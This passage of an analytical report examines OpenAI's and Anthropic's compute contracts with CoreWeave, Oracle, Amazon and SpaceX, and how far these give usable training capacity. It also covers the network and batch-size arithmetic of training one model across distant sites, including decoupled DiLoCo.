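CoreWeave was the first neocloud to benefit from Microsoft's looser terms. In March 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a contract worth up to $11.9 billion for dedicated capacity to train and run OpenAI's models. Bloomberg's *Cloud Provider CoreWeave Inks $11.9 Billion Contract With OpenAI* (2025) reports that the contract runs for five years. OpenAI also received $350 million of CoreWeave's shares. The companies agreed to up to $4 billion more in May and up to another $6.5 billion in September, when CoreWeave (2025) said the new capacity would power the training of OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models.

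Amazon signed its first contract with OpenAI within a week of the end of Microsoft's right of first refusal. The table includes OpenAI's lease of the Ohio campus, which provides space and power but no accelerators.

| Supplier | Size | Term | Start | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion, on top of earlier commitments | Not published | Agreed October 2025 | Azure services |
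| Oracle | About $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts | About five years | 2027 | Stargate data centres |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Five years for the first contract | Agreed March to September 2025 | Training and running models |
| Amazon | $38 billion, then $100 billion more | Seven years, then eight | Agreed November 2025 and February 2026 | Training and running models |
| Google | Not published | Not published | Agreed 2025 | Not published |
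| SB Energy | 10 gigawatts of data-centre space | 20 years | Agreed August 2026 | Site for OpenAI's computing |

The four contracts of known value add up to about $710 billion. Oracle's is the largest, and its average of $60 billion a year is more than three times the $18 billion a year from Amazon's two contracts. Microsoft's $250 billion contract could be a large or modest part of OpenAI's yearly spending, depending on how long it runs.

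None of the stated uses reserves capacity for training alone, so OpenAI can move most of these machines between training and serving customers.

OpenAI has made little use of its permission to build. Its partners announced Stargate in January 2025 as a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years, with OpenAI as one of the investors. But Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, and SB Energy will own the Ohio campus. Leasing a campus gives OpenAI more control than an ordinary cloud contract, because it has the site for 20 years and can choose what to install there. However, the Ohio lease's 10 gigawatts can't be meaningfully added to the 4.5 gigawatts from Oracle, because the Oracle contract includes chips and the Ohio site still needs them.

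OpenAI's spending plans have grown along with its list of suppliers. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that a July company presentation projected about $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. In February, OpenAI had told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion. Part of the 43% increase may come from a wider definition, since the February figure covered "compute" and the July figure added "infrastructure".

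OpenAI expected to spend roughly $50 billion in 2026, so it would have to average about $200 billion a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach $856 billion. The same presentation projected that revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. The $856 billion is planned spending, and OpenAI can cut any part not yet under contract if revenue falls short.

### Amazon as Anthropic's main training partner

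Anthropic never gave a cloud company the exclusivity that Microsoft had. In November 2024, it named Amazon its primary cloud and training partner and said it would train future models on Trainium, but it kept using Google's TPUs. Its minimum commitment to Google has since grown to $121.3 billion, more than its $110.0 billion commitment to Amazon, so being the primary partner does not mean that Amazon supplies most of Anthropic's computing.

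The public terms oblige Anthropic to spend money with Amazon, but not to train a particular model on Amazon's chips. The investment firm InterCapital describes the April 2026 agreement as more than $100 billion of spending on Amazon's cloud over ten years, with up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Anthropic could in principle meet a spending minimum by serving customers on Trainium while training its largest model on TPUs. This would be difficult in practice if most of its largest clusters contained Trainium, but it would not breach the spending commitment.

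The minimum payment would also cover only a small part of the maximum capacity. At Oracle's price, $110 billion buys 8.3 gigawatt-years, but using 5 gigawatts for ten years would take 50. Trainium may well cost less per gigawatt than the Nvidia systems Oracle buys, but not as little as a sixth of their price. Either Anthropic will pay Amazon far more than the minimum, or it will use the full 5 gigawatts for only a short part of the period, if at all. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the guaranteed $110 billion as the price of the full 5 gigawatts.

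Anthropic has spent years developing software that decides which work to run on which company's chips. According to Forlini, this software reduces Anthropic's dependence on any one supplier. For example, Anthropic can serve customers on Amazon's chips while training on Google's. The software does not necessarily let one training run use both, because developers normally train a large model on one type of chip. Having several suppliers therefore increases Anthropic's total computing power more than the size of its largest possible run.

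### Does a single supplier limit the largest run?

Exclusivity may tie a developer to one supplier, but it limits the developer's training runs to what that supplier's largest available cluster can handle only under certain conditions. The developer cannot use anyone else's machines, the supplier cannot add to its clusters, each run has to fit in one cluster, and the size of a run depends only on the size of the cluster.

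A developer with a formal tie to one supplier can sometimes still use other companies' machines. OpenAI was tied to Microsoft until January 2025, but Microsoft could approve exceptions and did so for Oracle's capacity in 2024. Anthropic's partnership with Amazon never prevented it from using Google's TPUs. Even a strict exclusivity clause allows the supplier to rent machines from another company and provide them to the developer, as Microsoft does with capacity from neoclouds. The developer can then use more computing power than its sole supplier's own data centres provide.

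A supplier can also build a larger cluster at the developer's request. Anthropic arranges most of its computing power 12 to 18 months in advance. Amazon or Microsoft could finish new buildings and fill them with chips in that time, but neither could add much in the next three months. Exclusive supply therefore limits a run that starts soon, but for a run two years away it matters less than how much the supplier is willing to spend.

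The limit may also be lower than the supplier's largest cluster. The supplier may need that cluster itself, and a cluster that a competitor has reserved for five years is not available at any price, so the argument has to refer to the largest available cluster. Outsiders can often find the size of a supplier's biggest campus from satellite pictures and permits, but they seldom know how much of it the supplier would let one customer use.

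Whether a training run has to fit into one cluster depends mainly on the network between sites, not on who supplies them. If two of Microsoft's sites were connected well enough, OpenAI could train across both without a second supplier. If no two sites were, adding Oracle would help only if Oracle had a bigger cluster than Microsoft.

A developer with a cluster half as large doesn't necessarily train its model with half as much computing, because it can train for longer. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 allowed for a run of between 90 and 165 days, and the longest run would use 83% more computing than the shortest on the same machines. Developers can't extend a run indefinitely, because competitors release better models in the meantime and newer chips make the old cluster less attractive.

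The argument therefore holds only for a developer that has strict exclusivity, needs to start soon and can't wait longer for the result. OpenAI's contracts suggest that even under exclusivity, the supplier's willingness to build was the main constraint. Once Microsoft's terms allowed it, OpenAI committed more money to Oracle than it later added at Microsoft. But OpenAI may also have wanted a second large supplier to improve its bargaining position, so this is weak evidence at best.

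### What CoreWeave promises OpenAI

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed in May 2025, defines a reservation as "the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration". OpenAI reserves capacity through separate order forms. The agreement covers "bare metal" computing, in which OpenAI gets whole physical machines and installs its own software.

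OpenAI gets a set number and type of machines, which CoreWeave cannot rent to anyone else at the same time. The definition does not entitle OpenAI to particular racks or require all the machines to be in one place, so exclusive use alone does not guarantee a training cluster. An order form could add both terms.

CoreWeave can replace hardware with the same kind of equipment if this does not delay delivery or make the service less suitable for OpenAI. It needs OpenAI's written consent to change the technical specification. OpenAI can use the machines to serve its own customers, but it needs CoreWeave's agreement to rent them to another company. Without that agreement, it can't rent out surplus capacity the way SpaceX did with Colossus 1.

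The master agreement contains no delivery dates and no fixed penalty for late delivery. Any such terms would be in the order forms. If a delay amounts to a serious breach and CoreWeave does not correct it in time, OpenAI can end the contract. If an event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a natural disaster or a power failure, holds up the service for 30 consecutive days, OpenAI can also cancel an order and recover unused prepayments.

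OpenAI would find it hard to recover the full cost of a delay. Neither OpenAI nor CoreWeave can claim lost revenue from the other, except in cases such as gross negligence. The first contract averages about $2.4 billion a year if OpenAI uses all of it. If all the machines arrived 60 days late, OpenAI would presumably not owe about $390 million of rent for those days, but it could not claim the revenue from customers it lost because a model came out two months late. A developer that needs machines by a set date for a frontier training run therefore bears much of the risk of delay itself.

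The contract strongly protects OpenAI once the machines are running. CoreWeave can suspend the service for only a few reasons, including a legal order, agreed maintenance, an event beyond its control or unpaid bills. For planned maintenance, it must give at least five business days' notice, or 24 hours if the work is critical. OpenAI does not pay for services that a suspension interrupts, unless the suspension was by legal order and OpenAI's own breach caused it.

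CoreWeave cannot end the contract just because it wants the machines back. It needs a cause, such as OpenAI's insolvency or a serious breach that OpenAI has failed to correct. Even unlawful use of the machines does not give CoreWeave the right to terminate. Its only remedy is to claim compensation from OpenAI for any resulting legal claims.

If OpenAI stopped paying and CoreWeave ended the contract, the service could continue for a transition period, with at least two weeks' notice before it stopped. CoreWeave removed the length of this period from the public version of the contract. Afterwards, CoreWeave could sell the servers or set them up for a new customer, and it would have to subtract the proceeds from what OpenAI owed. Unless OpenAI defaults, the machines are OpenAI's to use for as long as the order form lasts. That makes them much safer to count towards a future training run than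 capacity the supplier can withdraw at will.

### SpaceX's contract with Anthropic

Anthropic has exclusive use of an entire SpaceX site but much weaker protection against losing it. When it announced the deal on May 6, 2026, it said it would use all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The contract soon grew to include part of Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000 GPUs. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares how the two companies have described the terms since.

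| Source of the terms | Monthly payment | Total | When either company can first give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first public prospectus, May 2026 | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion | No initial period stated |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | $43.75 to $46.25 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | Up to $120.5 billion | January and March 2027, under two agreements |

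Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total in its headline when SpaceX filed the first version of the deal, although either company could leave after paying for a few months. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reported, from documents Reuters had seen, that the maximum had risen to $84.5 billion by late September. It rose by another $36 billion in the following month.

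The price appears to include a premium for flexibility. At $1.25 billion a month, 325,000 GPUs cost about $5.27 per GPU-hour. That is 48% more than Oracle's contract with OpenAI implies, even though Colossus 1 dates from 2024 and Oracle will install newer chips. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its short-term computing costs more. If Anthropic paid the same rate for everything in the October agreements, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs, but newer chips may cost more.

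SpaceX asked for the short notice period. In May, Elon Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease, after which either company could cancel on 90 days' notice. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes him as explaining that "we might need the compute back". SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison, disclosed that the company was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 at the time.

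The notice period also helped SpaceX keep the contract out of its public filings. Companies have to publish contracts on which their business substantially depends, and in late May the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, asked whether SpaceX had considered filing this one. SpaceX's lawyers answered that the company did not substantially depend on Anthropic, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and SpaceX could easily rent the machines to other customers or use them for its own models.

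An unnamed "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5% in the third. Bloomberg reported that this customer is Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). If so, Anthropic paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the third quarter, or $1.7 billion a month, which is plausible for a contract partway between $1.25 billion and $3.1 billion a month. Google also pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for computing.

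The October terms give both companies more certainty than the June ones, but only until the spring. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the first agreement could end in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May. If SpaceX delivers everything in December as planned and both agreements end then, Anthropic will have paid between $12 billion and $19 billion from December, depending on how the $3.1 billion is divided between the agreements. That is 10 to 15% of the $120.5 billion maximum.

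Musk has also claimed that SpaceX has the right to reclaim the machines if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", Fortune reported in May. The companies' press release did not mention such a right, and it is unclear whether the contract contains it. If it does, SpaceX has a power that CoreWeave expressly gave up in its contract with OpenAI, and whether a training run in progress can continue could depend on who decides what harms humanity.

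Anthropic presented the SpaceX machines mainly as a way to serve customers. When it announced the deal, it lifted the five-hour usage caps for most paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Anthropic also raised limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and on its API. Anthropic had been short of capacity, and its core services had been available only about 99.1% of the time, equivalent to almost 80 hours of downtime a year. It may also use some of the machines for research or training, since the published terms don't prevent this.

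### Counting machines that either side can withdraw

The SpaceX machines are as usable as any others for a run that starts now. A 100-day run that began on December 5, 2026 would finish on March 15, 2027, before either company could leave under the October terms. A run of the same length that began on February 1 would finish on May 12, about five weeks after SpaceX could have taken back the machines under the first agreement.

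Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so a run that loses its cluster can continue from one of them on other machines. If SpaceX gave notice on the first day of a 100-day run, Anthropic could complete nine tenths of it at Colossus and would need a similar cluster for the last ten days. Finding one at short notice might take much longer than ten days, and moving the run from Nvidia's chips to TPUs or Trainium would need extra work. Few developers with an alternative would plan their most important run this way.

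Either company may stay well beyond the spring, because ending the agreements would force SpaceX to replace a third of its revenue and Anthropic to find a large amount of computing power in a market where it has been short of capacity. But SpaceX has told the SEC that it could easily find other uses for the machines, and Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated sites open. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX agreements first, because they seem to cost the most and are the easiest to leave. Anthropic's training capacity need not fall if it leaves for something better, so the risk to its next large run comes mainly from SpaceX leaving first.

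Losing SpaceX's machines could reduce Anthropic's training capacity even if Anthropic uses them only to serve customers. Suppose a developer needs 1.5 gigawatts to serve its customers and has 3 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt from SpaceX that it uses only for those customers. It has 1.5 gigawatts left for research and training. If SpaceX takes its gigawatt back and the developer keeps serving the same customers, only 0.5 gigawatts remain for research and training, a fall of two thirds. The developer could protect its training by turning customers away, but it would then lose some of the revenue that pays for its clusters.

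For the same reason, an analyst should not simply leave such capacity out. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, of which $5.0 billion was for short-term computing. It has not named the supplier, but the amount is close to what SpaceX earned from Customer B. Leaving out all short-term capacity would remove half of Anthropic's computing bill. It would remove a smaller share of the computing itself, because short-term capacity costs more. If it cost 48% more, as SpaceX's machines do compared with Oracle's, it would make up about 41% of the computing Anthropic bought.

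Capacity under a contract that either side can end therefore belongs in an estimate of what a developer could train today, but only up to the date when the developer could lose the machines. An estimate for a run in late 2027 should give one figure with the SpaceX capacity and another without it. The second figure is safer for judging whether Anthropic can be sure of carrying out a run of a given size. The contract's $120.5 billion maximum isn't useful for either figure, because it assumes both companies stay until 2029.

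Some of the capacity that could replace the SpaceX machines is uncertain too. The version of its prospectus that Anthropic filed on November 2 lists $895.4 billion of commitments. About $213.8 billion of that either carries termination rights or depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a data centre. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027. SpaceX can give notice from January, about nine months earlier.

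## When separate sites can train one model

A developer that can keep its machines for a whole training run also has to be able to use them together. The five sites Fluidstack is supplying to Anthropic will hold 1,428 megawatts of computers in total, but the largest will hold only 430. Anthropic could train one model on all five if the links between them are fast enough. Otherwise, its largest run there has to fit into 430 megawatts, and the other four sites can only be used for other work.

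### Why chips wait for each other

Frontier developers normally use synchronous training, in which all accelerators combine their results at every step before continuing. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of a batch of data. It calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) to reduce the error. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part holds up the entire job because the other GPUs sit idle until it finishes.

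Engineers call this way of dividing the work data parallelism, and it needs one large exchange per step. But a frontier model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers also have to divide the model itself. With pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers. With tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculation inside each layer and have to combine their results several times before the layer is finished.

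### From one rack to another state

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so developers usually keep it within a rack or a similar group of closely wired chips. At Fairwater, Microsoft's new family of AI data centres, each rack holds up to 72 Nvidia GPUs that exchange data at 1.8 terabytes a second, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). Google wires together larger groups, with 9,600 chips in a TPU 8t superpod, according to StorageReview.

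Between racks, each Fairwater GPU has a connection of 800 gigabits a second, at most about a tenth of its speed inside the rack. This is enough for pipeline and data parallelism among hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Microsoft gave the buildings two storeys to keep the cables short. Google Cloud says its equivalent network, Virgo, links 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data centre and carries up to 47 petabits a second. That is about 350 gigabits a second for each chip.

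A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, so several buildings on one campus can work much like a single building if the owner lays enough fibre between them. Neighbouring sites are harder to join, but a few suppliers now offer this. In October 2026, WhiteFiber began selling two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one logical cluster (Lagonsin, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, 2026). *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), by WEKA, a WhiteFiber partner, gives the link's capacity as 136 terabits a second and its round-trip delay as 0.9 milliseconds. Light takes 0.83 milliseconds to make that trip through fibre, so better equipment could hardly shorten the delay.

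The two Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft joined them with a dedicated fibre network that it calls the AI WAN. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes Microsoft's claim that it supports up to 400 terabits a second. If 200,000 GPUs at one site shared all of that, each would get 2 gigabits a second, one four-hundredth of its bandwidth to the rest of the site. A developer would normally send only gradients over a link like this, once per step.

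### How much data crosses between two sites

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters at two sites, each of which processes half of every batch. The gradient contains one number for each parameter. At 2 bytes per number, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes at every step, which is 16 terabits. If a step takes 20 seconds, the necessary speed depends on how much of the exchange happens while the chips are still calculating:

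- Hidden entirely behind the calculation: 16 terabits ÷ 20 seconds = 0.8 terabits a second
- Squeezed into 2 seconds after it: 16 terabits ÷ 2 seconds = 8 terabits a second

The slower link adds no time if everything goes well, while a separate 2-second exchange makes the run 10% longer. In practice, the link speed required is between these two cases. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* points out that chips can send the gradients for a model's last layers while still working on the earlier ones. However, they have nothing to send at the start of a step.

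Even 8 terabits a second is modest for dedicated fibre. According to Epoch AI, one pair of fibres can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits a second each, and this exchange would need ten of those channels. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes to send the same gradient.

Distance matters little for an exchange that happens once per step. Light crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds, a tiny part of a 20-second step. Real networks are slower, and NVIDIA says delays between regions are often 20 milliseconds or more, but 20 milliseconds is still only a thousandth of the step.

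Tensor parallelism would be too slow over the same distance. If the model has 100 layers and each needs four exchanges, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, the chips have to wait 400 times. At 5 milliseconds per wait, this adds 2 seconds even if the messages are tiny. Chips usually process a batch in several portions, and with ten portions the delay would reach 20 seconds and double the length of the step.

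The messages are also large. DeepSeek v3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens (words or parts of words). A batch of 60 million tokens, with 16,000 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, produces 1.9 terabytes of results per exchange. Over 400 exchanges, each site would send about 770 terabytes per step instead of 2 terabytes.

Pipeline parallelism can tolerate a slower link. If one site held the first 50 layers and the other the last 50, results would cross the link once in each direction, again about 1.9 terabytes each way. That is close to the volume of the gradients, but the developer would have to schedule the work carefully so that neither site waited for the other. Data parallelism is simpler, which helps explain why developers use it between sites.

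Adding chips increases the bandwidth the link needs. The gradient stays the same size, but more chips finish the same batch sooner, which leaves less time to send it. If the developer doubled the chips at both sites, steps would take 10 seconds and the hidden exchange would need 1.6 terabits a second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes the same problem inside clusters. A developer can lengthen the steps again by using larger batches, but beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, more data per step hardly improves the gradient.

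Epoch AI analysed a much larger hypothetical case, in which 23 data centres near gas power plants in the eastern United States would draw 10 gigawatts in total and be joined by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, completing a step every 4.8 seconds. With a link of 6 petabits a second between neighbours, each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

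The result depends heavily on batch size. Extrapolating from a published study, Epoch AI assumed batches of 1.1 billion tokens, about 17 times the largest batch for DeepSeek v3. If the largest useful batch were a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, a step would take 1.2 seconds and the same exchange could make the run 18% longer, unless the developer overlapped part of the exchange with the calculation. That delay would still be tolerable for a developer with no other way to get 10 gigawatts.

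A developer has other reasons to prefer one campus. Long links can break, software for many sites is harder to write, and each site needs its own permits. Some future training method might need more communication than links between distant sites can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest sites they can and spread out only when they run short of power in one place.

### Completed runs and announced networks

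Several developers have trained large models across more than one building or site, but suppliers have announced much larger networks than anyone is known to have used for a single training run.

| Project | Location | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Gemini model (2023) | Several Google sites | Superpods of 4,096 TPUs | Completed run |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | More than one OpenAI cluster | Perhaps 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs | Completed run |
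| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Nearby Google buildings | Perhaps 18,000 to 180,000 TPUs | Completed run |
| Nvidia's experiment (May 2025) | Two data centres 1,000 km apart | 340 billion parameters | Test |
| Fairwater | Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 km apart | Designed for hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Announced as a working network in November 2025 |
| Google's Virgo network | Several sites | More than 1 million TPUs | Stated capability |

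Google has the longest public record of training one model across sites. Each superpod held one complete copy of the first Gemini model, and Google used data parallelism between superpods, both within and between sites. All the superpods trained synchronously. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings in the same way. The chip count in the table is Epoch AI's estimate and assumes a 100-day run. Epoch AI suspects that the run used two to four buildings.

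OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood, but it is less clear how far apart they were. An OpenAI paper that Lockwood quotes describes synchronous jobs that fill most of a data centre "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid", which suggests regional distances. Nvidia's experiment is better evidence for training across 1,000 kilometres, but its 340-billion-parameter model has only a third as much gradient to exchange as the model in the example.

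Microsoft designed Fairwater for longer distances. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft said its network would let sites in different states train one model together. It named OpenAI and its own researchers among the users but did not name a model that the two sites had finished training together. Russinovich said at the time that nobody had "really run into that problem yet", because no one else had reached the necessary scale. This seems to conflict with Google's earlier multi-site runs, unless he meant training across distant regions.

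Google Cloud says Virgo can connect more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster. But Google might never use such a cluster for a single model, and a customer might never be able to rent one.

Amazon has instead concentrated Anthropic's machines at its New Carlisle campus, part of a programme called Project Rainier. The campus holds 818,000 H100-equivalents, and long-distance links are not a constraint there. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it trains Claude on Trainium and was still working closely with Amazon on Project Rainier, but did not say whether a single training run had used the whole campus.

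xAI also began with one large cluster. It brought 100,000 Nvidia H100s online in Memphis in September 2024, after 122 days of construction, as Fortune (2024) reported. A year later, SemiAnalysis counted roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s at Colossus 1. It called the site the largest fully operational single cluster, setting aside Google's multi-site training.

The name Colossus now covers more than one cluster. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, describes three buildings on both sides of the Tennessee-Mississippi border with 770,000 GPUs, but the shared name doesn't prove that the buildings can train one model. Anthropic now uses all of Colossus 1, so Grok can't be training on all three. Announced dates also need checking. In January 2026, Elon Musk called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but satellite images at the time suggested that it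 had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested.

The completed runs show that frontier developers can train across buildings and probably across neighbouring sites. A frontier run across 1,000 kilometres looks feasible based on calculations, but there is still no public evidence that anyone has finished one.

### Training with less communication

Researchers are also trying to make sites exchange data less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

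shared change = average over all sites of (parameters at the last exchange − parameters now)

A second optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into changes to the model) treats this average as a gradient and updates the shared model. Every site then continues training from the updated model. A later version avoids bursts of traffic by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them one at a time.

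Both versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each site sends fragments to a central program, which can combine whatever has arrived. The program usually allows a short grace period so that more sites can contribute. A site that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later.

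In the experiments, each of 24 fragments crossed the network once every 24 steps. For the trillion-parameter model in the example, this schedule would cut average traffic from 0.8 terabits a second to about 33 gigabits. A developer could rent that capacity without laying new fibre.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a test in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The method was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. This is plausible, because sending the model's full gradient over such a link would take 38 to 96 seconds at every step.

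Douillard and colleagues found that dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters performed about as well when trained on eight separate groups of chips as when trained by the standard method. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens using separate groups, averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for the standard method. They also found that training on separate groups compared more favourably as models grew.

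Decoupled training also copes better with chip failures, however close together the chips are. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average, so some chip failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that could drop failed machines and continue did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for the decoupled method. They chose a high failure rate, so the gap would probably be smaller in a real cluster of today's size.

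These experiments are far smaller than frontier training runs. By a standard rule of thumb, training a dense model takes six calculations per parameter per token, which gives 3 × 10^22 calculations for the 5-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI considered Grok 4 the largest run up to the autumn of 2025, and its figures imply about 5 × 10^26 calculations for that model, or about 17,000 times as many. Companies may have tested such methods at larger scale without publishing the results, but a forecaster can't assume that they have.

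Other researchers have changed which sites communicate and what they send. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) let each site exchange updates with a few partners instead of with every other site at once. Their method performed about as well as DiLoCo when all links were equally fast and much better when some were slower than others. But training quality can suffer as the number of sites grows. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) reduced this loss by sending only a small part of the model to each partner, which let every site have more partners.

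Compression might eventually let sites divide training in ways that require more communication. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, divided long texts among distant machines, which normally requires very fast links. They compressed the traffic by more than 95% and trained billion-parameter models over links of 300 megabits a second as quickly as a conventional cluster with links of 100 gigabits a second.

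Much of this research is for people who want to pool machines over the internet. Epoch AI finds that such projects have been growing about twentyfold a year and that the method is technically feasible at frontier scale. But it doubts they will gather enough computing power to compete this decade. That doubt doesn't apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, which already have the machines and only need to connect a few large sites.

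### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data, places the heaviest demands on the network. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing.

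A remote site with a recent copy of the model can generate attempts without exchanging gradients with other sites. Suppose it stores 8 bytes for each token, to record the token and the probability the model gave it. An attempt of 20,000 tokens then takes up 160 kilobytes, and 100,000 attempts take up 16 gigabytes. This is less than a hundredth of the 2 terabytes that a single step of pretraining would send across the link.

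The larger transfer goes the other way, sending the remote site new parameters as the model improves. Sending 2 terabytes every ten minutes would take 27 gigabits a second. If a new copy of the model arrives late, the site can keep using the old one for a while, although attempts from an outdated model gradually become less useful for training.

The chips that update the model still have to communicate quickly, and each remote site needs enough well-connected chips to run a complete copy of the model. But a developer has less need for a single large site when it devotes more of its final run to reinforcement learning. If generating attempts took 80% of the computing, for example, a developer could carry out a one-gigawatt run with only 200 megawatts in its central cluster.

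### Why developers avoid mixing chips

Fast links don't help much if the sites contain chips that work badly together. The simplest problem is a difference in speed. If half the machines are 18% slower than the rest and all get the same amount of work, the faster half waits at every step and the cluster loses about 10% of its computing power. A developer can avoid most of this loss by giving slower chips a smaller share of each batch.

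Different families of chip are harder to combine. GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips need different software to run the same model and to exchange results. They have different amounts of memory, so the developer may have to divide the model differently on each. A group of 72 GPUs also needs a quite different arrangement from a superpod of 9,600 TPUs. The chips can round numbers slightly differently too, which makes it harder to find the cause when training goes wrong.

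Less frequent communication eases some of these problems. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of TPU, whose natural speeds differed by up to 18%, and deliberately added more variation. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With the decoupled method, this rose to 100%, and the model scored about the same. Without the grace period, the model's average on vision tests fell from about 37% to 26%, because the program often combined updates from only one group.

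That experiment used a small model and only Google's TPUs, so it is weak evidence that a frontier model could be trained on TPUs and Trainium together. Anthropic already divides its work among several chip families, and could more easily pretrain on one while using another to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

Colossus 1 suggests that mixing chips can cause trouble even when they all come from one company. In June 2026, the site contained H100s, H200s and newer B200s with a combined power of 340 megawatts, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX could not make the site work for Grok because of network delays, ageing equipment and the mixture of chips. A different explanation for the rental is that SpaceX had machines to spare.

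Willison records Musk saying that SpaceXAI had moved training to Colossus 2 before it leased out Colossus 1. Both accounts could be true. Colossus 1's mixed cluster may have become the worse choice once Colossus 2 was available, since Colossus 2 was to use only Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* says Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to serve customers, which requires much less coordination between chips than training does. If so, the site adds 340 megawatts to Anthropic's capacity but adds little to the size of the largest training run it could do.

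### What a contract would have to promise

To be sure of a working cluster, a developer with exclusive use of its machines still needs the contract to settle four things:

- where the machines will be, or how far apart they may be;
- how fast the network must be within and between buildings, and who will pay for it;
- which chips the supplier will install, and whether it may mix generations;
- how much working capacity will arrive together, and when.

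Published terms rarely cover all four.

| Agreement | Location | Network | Chips | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SpaceX, Colossus 1 | One named site | Already installed | Mixed Nvidia GPUs | Already running |
| Anthropic's Fluidstack sites | Five named sites | No link between sites disclosed | TPUs | Racks arrive in stages |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom, April 2026 | Mostly in the United States | Not published | Next-generation TPUs | From 2027 |
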